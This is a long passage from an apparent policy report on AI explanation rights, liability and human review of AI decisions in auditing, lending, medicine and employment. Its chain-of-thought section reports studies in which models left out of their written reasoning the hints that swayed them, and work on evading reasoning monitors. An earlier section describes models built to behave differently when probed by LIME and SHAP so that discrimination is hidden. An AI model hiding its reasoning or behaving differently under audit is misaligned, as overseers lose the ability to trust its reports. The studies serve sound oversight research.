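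None of these studies concerned AI. The blame model suggests that a named signature would expose the partner to more blame for both kinds of mistake. The partner might then check the tool more carefully, but would have no new reason to prefer the more accurate option.

### How liability rules shift the balance

Liability rules can change the ratio itself. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, model a doctor who receives a diagnosis from an opaque AI system and wants only to minimise liability. The model has four possible results:

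1. The doctor agrees with the AI and it is right, so nobody is liable.
2. The doctor agrees and it is wrong, so the doctor bears some share of the loss and the manufacturer may bear the rest.
3. The doctor disagrees and the AI is right, so the doctor bears the whole loss.
4. The doctor disagrees and the AI is wrong, so nobody is liable.

Let p be the chance that the AI is right, L the full loss, and s the share of it that the doctor bears after agreeing with a wrong diagnosis. The doctor's expected loss is (1 − p) × s × L from agreeing and p × L from disagreeing, so agreeing is better for the doctor whenever p is greater than s ÷ (1 + s). A doctor who would bear the whole loss agrees if the AI is more likely than not to be right. The threshold falls from one in two to one in three for a doctor who would bear half the loss, and to one in five for a doctor who would bear a quarter.

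Doctors practice defensive medicine when they order tests or avoid risky patients to reduce the threat of a lawsuit. Wei and colleagues see agreeing with the machine for the same reason as a new form of defensive medicine. They argue that reliable explanations would let doctors use their own expertise to judge the machine's diagnosis instead.

In the model, p is the AI's overall accuracy, but a doctor who disagrees with the AI has information of their own. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses, the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and the doctor 95 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases they would disagree 140 times, with the AI right in 45 and the doctor in 95, so the AI has only a 32 per cent chance of being right when they disagree. A doctor who would bear the whole loss from following a wrong recommendation should trust their own judgement, but one who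 would bear only a quarter of it should agree with the AI, which would lead to 50 more wrong diagnoses across the 1,000 cases.

The model also assumes that the manufacturer shares the loss, which favours agreement with the system. But Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases across 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016, and they expect patients to sue the doctor or hospital when a claim against the manufacturer looks too difficult. The EU's new product liability rules may make claims against manufacturers easier, which would compensate more patients but could also make it safer for doctors to agree with a bad system.

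The model also assumes that agreeing with the AI is never riskier for the doctor than disagreeing with it. But when the AI recommends an unusual treatment, negligence law may protect a doctor who gives standard care and expose one who follows the AI to liability. Wei and colleagues' result therefore applies better to a diagnosis that either the doctor or the AI could reasonably have made than to a five-fold dose of chemotherapy.

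Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. If an audit firm had to pay the full loss from every missed misstatement, it would pay the same whether the partner followed the tool or overrode it, so it would prefer the option with the lower expected loss. Negligence can lead to the same choice, but only if the court knows which option was more accurate and treats that option as reasonable. With an opaque tool, the court would need good test results, not just evidence of what other firms did.

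Strict liability also affects how widely a firm uses the tool. Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that, where only one party can prevent an accident, a negligence rule may lead that party to take proper care but engage in too much of the activity, because it does not pay for the harm that remains. Under that rule, an audit firm that had tested its tool properly could ignore losses from the few contracts the tool would still miss when deciding whether to use it on 50 audits or 5,000. Under strict liability, the firm would have to count those losses.

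Making audit firms pay for every loss would be expensive. A careful auditor can still miss a well-hidden fraud, and a single failure can cost investors more than the firm earned from decades of auditing that client. Firms might raise their fees or refuse risky clients, and the rule would have less effect on a firm that could not afford to pay. Equal damages would not equalise reputational harm either. A partner might still reject the better tool if newspapers would cover a mistake made by trusting AI more prominently than an ordinary missed contract.

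## When does the law require an explanation, and can an AI supply a true one?

Wei and colleagues want explanations for the doctor who makes the decision, but lawmakers have mostly given the right to an explanation to the people a decision affects. A bank may have to tell a customer why it refused a loan, while the employee who signed the refusal may have no right to an explanation from the company that built the model.

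A refused borrower wants to know whether the bank had the right facts, whether it acted lawfully and what would change the result. The employee needs an explanation to judge whether the model's recommendation is sound before signing. A short list of reasons is seldom enough for that, though it may be enough for the borrower to start a complaint.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. These are mainly decisions that have serious effects and are made without real human involvement.

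In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what a company has to disclose. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good.

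The court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The agency does not have to disclose its full algorithm, but it cannot use the complexity of the calculation as a reason to refuse an explanation. The Austrian court could decide that it was enough to tell CK how far the result would have changed if her data had been different.

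The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible story that the agency made up afterwards. The agency has to explain any difference between its real assessment and the score it sent CK. A company that does not understand its own model may find this hard.

CK also has no easy way to tell whether an explanation is true. The Austrian judge worried that companies could send people false information. An expert he consulted proposed giving CK the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores that the agency had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could then have checked whether her score fitted the pattern. The EU court did not give her a right to all of this. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may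 see.

Someone independent can therefore compare the explanation with the real calculation, but only if the dispute gets that far. Few people would persist as long as CK did over a contract worth €120 a year. An Austrian court had already ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, more than five years before the EU court's judgment.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions people make with AI advice, so a bank could not avoid it by having an employee approve each of the model's refusals. Under Article 86, people can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision significantly and adversely affects them. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring and recruitment, but only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

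The Act's requirements for these uses were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements, so a claimant could argue that it already applies. But the rules on which systems count as high-risk also appear to be postponed, and most deployers will probably treat December 2027 as the starting date for explanations too.

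Neither right helps an engagement partner much, because both protect individuals and the client in an audit is normally a company. The Act also does not list auditing as a high-risk use. A partner who wants an explanation from the vendor has to get it through the firm's contract.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision.

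According to official commentary from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

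The regulation includes sample forms with common reasons for refusal, but a lender cannot just tick the closest one. An appendix reproduced on the website CustomsMobile gives the example of a lender that considers references only from banks, not from finance companies. Its notice should read "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that lenders could not use a model's complexity as an excuse for failing to give specific reasons. The second, issued in 2023, added that lenders using AI could not rely on the bureau's sample forms if the reasons listed there did not reflect the real ones.

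The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" (quoted in America's Credit Unions, *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court.

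The withdrawal did not change the law. A lender must still give accurate and specific reasons, and nothing in the statute exempts opaque models. The CFPB may also have largely returned to the position in its 2022 circular. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that in May 2026 the bureau issued Circular 2026-03, which makes lenders that use machine learning fully responsible for giving specific, accurate reasons.

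### What a clinician must be able to review

US medical device law comes closer to giving the professional an explanation, although it does so by regulating the developer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, and many devices need its permission before they go on sale. Since 2016, the law has exempted software that meets all four of these conditions:

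- it does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart traces;
- it works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
- it supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations about it;
- it enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency applies the conditions. A tool that reads scans for a radiologist never qualifies, because it analyses images.

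The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language what the software is for, which data it needs, how they developed it and how well it performed in clinical studies. Doctors should be able to tell whether the patients in the data resemble their own. For each recommendation, the software should also show relevant information about the patient and flag anything missing or unexpected. The FDA expects this even if the software is complex or proprietary.

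One of the FDA's examples is a tool that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. It qualifies because the oncologist can see how the developer chose the studies, read the full reports, and find out which studies most closely match the patient. The FDA contrasts it with a tool, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram based on the patient's records and the radiologist's report. This tool does not qualify because the doctor does not know exactly which information it considers, whether the developers tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

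Most of the information the FDA asks for concerns the data and the tests, and a developer could provide it even for an opaque model. The key variables are harder to identify, since the developer of a neural network would probably have to estimate them with a separate method. The doctor's review would then depend on whether that estimate was accurate.

An explanation also does not help a doctor who has no time to read it. The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth condition, partly because automation bias increases under time pressure. Software that warns of sepsis would fail this condition even with an excellent explanation. Many healthcare settings could count as time-critical, according to an article in the National Law Review.

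Software that fails a condition may still be lawful, but the FDA treats it as a device and can require evidence that it is safe and effective. In effect, US law lets a developer choose between equipping doctors to review the recommendations and having a regulator examine the tests. An audit firm that buys an opaque contract tool has no regulator to examine the tests for it, so it has to examine them itself.

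The exemption also depends on the developer's intent, and nobody checks whether a particular doctor reviewed anything. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten US physicians, who worried that they or their colleagues might accept an AI's recommendation by default in a fast-paced hospital. They also worried that a system's data might miss what a doctor learns at the bedside, fail to reflect local conditions or lag behind new guidelines. A description of the data would address those worries better than an explanation of the algorithm.

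### A refused loan

Suppose a US lender scores applicants on four factors and approves anyone with at least 200 points. An applicant for a $10,000 loan scores 170, and the lender has to decide which factors to give as the main reasons for the denial.

Regulation B's official commentary allows more than one method. The lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed or among all applicants. The figures below are invented.

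| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 | 52 | 75 |
| Credit card balances | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 44 | 60 |
| Recent credit applications | 50 | 56 | 58 |
| Total | 170 | 202 | 233 |

If the lender gives two reasons and compares the applicant with people who barely passed, it will list card balances (20 points short) and recent credit applications (6 points short). If it compares the applicant with everyone, it will list income (25 points short) and length of credit history (20 points short). The two notices share no reasons, yet both accurately name factors that the lender scored.

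Both notices also omit that the applicant was 30 points short and which change would make up the difference. Suppose paying off the credit cards would add 35 points. An applicant who reads "income" and "length of credit history" might not reapply for years, although they could have qualified next month. An explanation of how different data would have changed the result, like the one the EU court suggested, would be more useful here.

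An explanation of a single refusal cannot show how well the scoring system's factors predict default, or whether the system rejects far more people from one ethnic group. US applicants have also lost a way to challenge such a pattern. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending rule could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even if the lender did not mean to discriminate.

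The notice is still useful for finding factual errors. If it lists high card balances and the applicant has no credit cards, the lender has probably used someone else's data. The applicant can spot this without understanding how the lender calculates the score.

### Why feature scores can mislead

The lender in this example can give accurate reasons because it can see the points for each factor. An opaque model has no such points, so developers often use a separate method to estimate how much each input contributed to an output. One popular method, SHAP, uses Shapley values from game theory. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs.

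Suppose a typical applicant has a 5 per cent risk of default, and a model puts a refused borrower's risk at 20 per cent. The borrower differs from the typical applicant in having high card balances and a new job. The table shows two ways the model might work.

| Applicant's situation | Risk if it takes both problems to raise it | Risk if either problem is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 5% | 5% |
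| High card balances only | 5% | 20% |
| New job only | 5% | 20% |
| Both problems | 20% | 20% |

If it takes both problems to raise the risk, the first one added changes nothing and the second adds 15 percentage points, so each problem gets a score of 7.5 points when averaged over both orders. The scores are the same if either problem is enough, because the first one then adds all 15 points and the second adds nothing.

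The borrower would therefore receive the same explanation from either model. But paying off the cards would cut the estimated risk to 5 per cent under one model and leave it at 20 per cent under the other. The scores are arithmetically correct, but neither the borrower nor the loan officer can work out from them how the model's estimate would change if the facts changed.

The scores also depend on choices made by whoever runs the method. A different "typical applicant" will produce different scores, just as the lender's choice of comparison changed the reasons in the notice. Krishna and colleagues, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), found that popular methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most to the same prediction, and that data scientists mostly had no principled way of choosing between them.

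A dishonest developer can exploit these methods, many of which test a model on artificial cases made by altering the inputs of a real case. Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that discriminated by race when they assessed real people but relied on a harmless input when a case looked artificial. The explanations often gave the harmless input as the main reason, so an outside reviewer who saw only the explanations could have approved a discriminatory model.

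Heatmaps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of a medical scan that led to the AI's conclusion, have a similar problem. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned. Some methods still produced much the same heatmaps. Those heatmaps mostly traced the edges in the picture, so they could look convincing to a radiologist while revealing little about the model.

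Rudin objected that a separate explanation cannot match an opaque model in every case. The legal scholars Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen are harsher, criticizing after-the-fact explanations as "insincere by design" (quoted in Mansi and Riedl). That seems too sweeping, because developers can use feature scores to find faults. If an audit tool's scores repeatedly rank the file name as the main reason, someone should investigate. But a lender that copies the highest-scoring features into a refusal notice may be giving reasons that misdescribe what the model did, which Regulation B forbids.

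A lender can do better by testing its claim on the model. It can lower the card balance in the borrower's application by $2,000, leave everything else unchanged, and run the model again. If the model then approves the loan, the lender can truthfully tell the borrower that a balance $2,000 lower would have been enough. The test does not reveal how the model works inside, but a regulator can repeat it if the lender has kept the same version of the model.

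### Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A language model can generate written reasons for its output, and the FRC suggested displaying the model's chain of thought so that auditors do not misread that output. But this text may not faithfully explain how the model reached its conclusion.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, or data attached to the question that contained it. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the researchers inferred that the hint had influenced it and checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

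Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. The chains of thought that left out the hint were also longer on average than those that mentioned it, so an auditor should not assume that an explanation is candid because it is long.

Something similar could easily happen in an audit. Suppose a client has stored a contract in a folder called "standard terms, no issues". The model might rate the contract as low risk because of the folder's name, then explain the rating with three sensible paragraphs about payment clauses. An audit firm can adapt Anthropic's method to check for this by running the same contracts with and without the reassuring name, counting how many ratings change, and checking how often the name appears in the written reasoning.

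The experiment is limited because both models date from early 2025 and because a model can follow a hint without working anything out. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models had much more difficulty hiding what they were doing when a task was too hard to complete without written reasoning. By that logic, the chain of thought behind a long revenue calculation should be more informative than one behind a quick judgement that a clause is normal, and the contract tool mostly makes quick judgements.

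Firms also cannot assume that newer models will be easier to follow. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become harder to monitor. Users also may not see the full reasoning. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning models in 2024, it chose to show users a model-written summary instead of the original chain of thought. An auditor who reads such a summary has to trust both that it matches the original and that the original reflects how the model reached its answer.

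The FRC's suggestion is still of some use. If the chain of thought contains an obvious mistake, such as reading a 90-day refund period as 9 days, the auditor has a good reason to reject the output. A chain of thought with no visible mistakes is much weaker evidence that the output is right. It would be sensible for a firm to let staff use the chain of thought to find errors, but not to accept it on the audit file as the reason for relying on the tool.

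### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

A signer benefits from an explanation only if it helps them tell good advice from bad. Early experiments were discouraging. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not make people's final answers more accurate than showing the AI's confidence alone, but they did make people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

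Health professionals seem to be susceptible too. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure, using written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI advice came from a sound model, and some from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to over-diagnose pneumonia in the very old. The explanations were heatmaps. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time.

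| AI advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| From the sound model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| From the biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model's heatmaps could highlight parts of the image irrelevant to the disease, which should have been a warning. But clinicians who saw the heatmaps did not do significantly better than those who saw only the biased advice. This is a serious problem for the FDA's fourth condition, under which an explanation is supposed to keep doctors from relying primarily on the software.

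Language models raise the same concern because they write fluent explanations for wrong answers as easily as for right ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

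Explanations can therefore help when they give people something to check, as Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that explanations rarely improve decisions, because most do not help a person verify the AI's answer. For example, highlighting a route through a maze lets a person confirm that a path exists, whereas listing the words that influenced an AI does not show that it was right to call a review positive.

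*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 people used an AI's advice to find the exit from a maze. The paper proposes that people weigh the effort of checking the advice against the benefit of being right. In easy mazes, explanations did not make people less likely to accept wrong advice, because checking took little effort anyway. In hard mazes, people who saw a highlighted route accepted wrong advice less often, because they could follow the route and see whether it hit a wall.

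The argument also explains the main use of a refusal notice, which is to help applicants catch errors. An applicant who knows their own card balance can check a reason based on it in seconds, so even a short reason may be enough. The same explanation is much less useful to the loan officer, who does not know the applicant's true balance.

### Citations as a cheaper check

In audit work, a citation to the source serves the same purpose as the highlighted route. Suppose that reading a contract in full takes 45 minutes, while reading a cited clause and the text around it takes three. Checking the tool's claims about 40 contracts would then take the team two hours instead of 30, so a busy auditor would be more likely to check them.

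In the FRC's example of a tool that summarises board minutes, the language model must cite a passage for every statement in its summary. The FRC expects this to help the reviewer and to make the model less likely to invent statements.

Citations help only if someone reads them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding et al., 2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. Trust fell among people who checked the citations. An audit firm that adds citations to its tool without requiring staff to open them could therefore make automation bias worse. The firm could reduce this risk by having reviewers record whether each clause they opened supported the tool's claim, and by planting a few false citations to see whether anyone notices.

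Citations also don't show what the tool left out. In the board-minutes example, the firm requires the auditor to read the minutes, which would catch an omission but removes most of the time the tool saves. Nobody could read several thousand contracts to check for omissions in the same way.

A firm could reduce the problem by making the tool cite clauses for negative findings too. When the tool reported that a contract contained no right of return, it would also list the clauses that came closest, perhaps those on warranties, cancellation and delivery. An auditor could read three clauses in a few minutes and might find that the one on delivery lets the customer send everything back. The list would not expose a right that the tool had failed to identify as relevant, or one in a side letter that the client never supplied. For those, the partner still needs the random sample and the comparison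 with cash received after the year end.

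## Does mandatory human review give the reviewer real control?

Citations help only people who have time to open them and the authority to act on what they find. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States increasingly require human review, in which a person checks an individual output and can change or reject it. Their rules describe the reviewer's powers in some detail but do not set a minimum review time or the share of the AI's mistakes a reviewer should catch.

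### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the rule is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects.

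In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made it harder for a bank to avoid the prohibition by having an employee approve each refusal. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a person known as OQ, and a bank then refused OQ a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. Otherwise, the law's protection would have had a gap. The bank could not have explained a calculation it had never seen, and SCHUFA could have refused to explain it because the bank made the decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", even where people were involved.

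The court took that description from the German court that referred the case, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, and did not examine how bank staff used the scores. It is therefore unclear how much independence a reviewer needs. If a score is right 98 per cent of the time, a conscientious loan officer will agree with it in about 98 per cent of cases, and an officer who accepts every score without opening the file will agree with it in all of them. Their decisions would differ only in the cases where the score was wrong.

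Article 22 does not define what a human reviewer must do. EU data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines they revised in 2018. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and are more permissive, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention.

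An organisation with a token reviewer may therefore break the law unintentionally, because it believes that a person made the decision and so never offers those safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found signs of this in recruitment. Many employers described their tools as supporting decisions, but often nobody was meaningfully involved, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

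In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO expects reviewers to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, consider the data behind a decision, and have the discretion to change that decision. They must act before the decision takes effect. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as review. One of the ICO's examples is a human resources manager who looks at clocking-in records before deciding whether to warn an employee about lateness.

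The ICO also considers occasional spot checks insufficient, because the decisions nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement. In an audit, a random sample of unselected contracts is good evidence for the engagement partner, who needs to know whether the accounts as a whole are sound. But a random sample of hiring decisions would not help a job applicant whose rejection was not in it.

The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a person to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would apparently meet this test even if that person never looked at it.

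The ICO's guidance was still a draft in August 2026. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a statutory code will follow and that courts will have to take it into account. Ministers can also specify by regulation which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful.

### The AI Act and the two-person rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

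The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if the requirement would be disproportionate. These exceptions cover many of the most likely users. Under the 2026 Digital Omnibus, these requirements apply from 2 December 2027.

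A second reviewer helps most if the two make different mistakes. White and colleagues, in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), found that Australian passport officers wrongly accepted 14 per cent of fraudulent photographs when comparing them with the person in front of them. If two such officers erred independently, they would both accept only about 2 per cent (0.14 × 0.14). But a face recognition system picks out people who look alike, so the same face may fool both officers. The second officer may also defer to the first, so a requirement to check "separately" should mean that the second does not know what the first decided.

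### California's rules for insurers and employers

Health insurers in the United States can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary. Before the legislature took up AI, California law already allowed only licensed clinicians to make such refusals, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024). SB 1120 added that an AI tool must not replace the clinician's decision. Insurers' associations opposed the bill unless the legislature removed the requirement for a clinician's final approval. XIFIN's *California Law Prohibits Health Insurance Companies from Using AI to Deny Healthcare* (2024) reports that the bill passed and took effect on 1 January 2025.

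The statute requires the clinician to be competent in the specific clinical issue and to consider the patient's history and circumstances and the requesting doctor's recommendation. A related law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*.

California's governor signed a similar rule for employers, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* sets out its terms, which apply from 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on one must direct a person to corroborate the decision, and may not use the output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer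 must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

An earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to the same committee's *SB 947* (2026). Under the final text, the reviewer can corroborate the decision with either the data behind the output or other relevant information. The difference could matter in a case like the one in National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, where software identifies an employee on protected leave as chronically absent. A reviewer who looks only at the timecards will confirm the absences. The reviewer needs the personnel file to see that they were lawful.

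The table compares what each rule gives or requires of the reviewer.

| Rule | Competence | Information | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as EU regulators read it | Enough to change the decision | All relevant data | Can change the decision | No minimum |
| UK test, in the ICO's draft | Trained in the system's logic, limits and risks | Data and factors behind the decision | Discretion to alter it | Before the decision takes effect, but no minimum |
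| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Necessary competence and training | Enough to interpret the output and know the system's limits | Can disregard, reverse or stop | No minimum |
| California SB 1120 | Licensed and competent in the clinical issue | Patient's history and circumstances, requesting doctor's advice | Makes the decision | No minimum |
| California SB 947 | No stated qualification | The system's data or other supporting information | Adverse finding bars use of the output | Before the employer uses the output, but no minimum |

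### Fifty denials in ten seconds

Reports about Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, suggest that a required signature may involve little review. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that a Cigna system called PxDx compared each claim with a list of tests that the company accepted for particular diagnoses. When a claim did not match the list, a company doctor signed the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to sign 50 denials at a time.

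At about 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, or about 2,000 a day including weekends.

Many states already required company doctors to review claims before rejecting them on medical grounds. Cigna's doctors had the qualifications and the formal authority to disagree, but former employees said the doctors did not see patients' records. Cigna also sent the doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared.

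Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screening, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. According to Healthcare Dive, Cigna also says that PxDx does not use AI to review claims. The published account describes a list of permitted combinations, which a doctor could have understood easily. If the published account is right, the doctors lacked time and information rather than an explanation of the system.

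One patient, himself a doctor, appealed against Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated in a company document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal, so the number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how many denials were wrong.

Patients sued, arguing that Cigna's policies promised them a decision by a medical director. In March 2025, a federal court in California let their class action proceed, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025). But InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* calls the ruling a partial win for the company.

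### Can people do what the rules assume?

According to the legal and policy scholar Ben Green, more time and information would not be enough to give reviewers real control. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that most assume abilities that people lack.

1. The policies rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong and to correct it.
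2. In experiments and in practice, people often accept wrong advice, and many of their overrides make the decision worse.
3. Common remedies, such as training and explanations, do not reliably solve either problem.
4. Requiring review therefore gives false reassurance. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will supervise it, then blame that person when it fails.

Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify doing so and to show evidence that people can perform the proposed oversight. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

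A study of radiologists provides some of the clearest evidence for his second step. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, and the researchers made some of these suggestions wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

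| Radiologist's experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group made the wrong call more often than not. The task was harder than deciding whether a scan showed cancer, since neighbouring categories can be difficult to tell apart. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of a good commercial system would be.

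Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in simulated baggage scans. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the scans contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. A reviewer of an accurate AI system is in much the same position, because almost every recommendation they check is correct.

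The AI Act relies partly on training, but a recent trial suggests that training has limits. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from a language model. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Those whose advice contained no deliberate errors averaged 85 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received wrong advice in three of the six cases averaged 73 per cent. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

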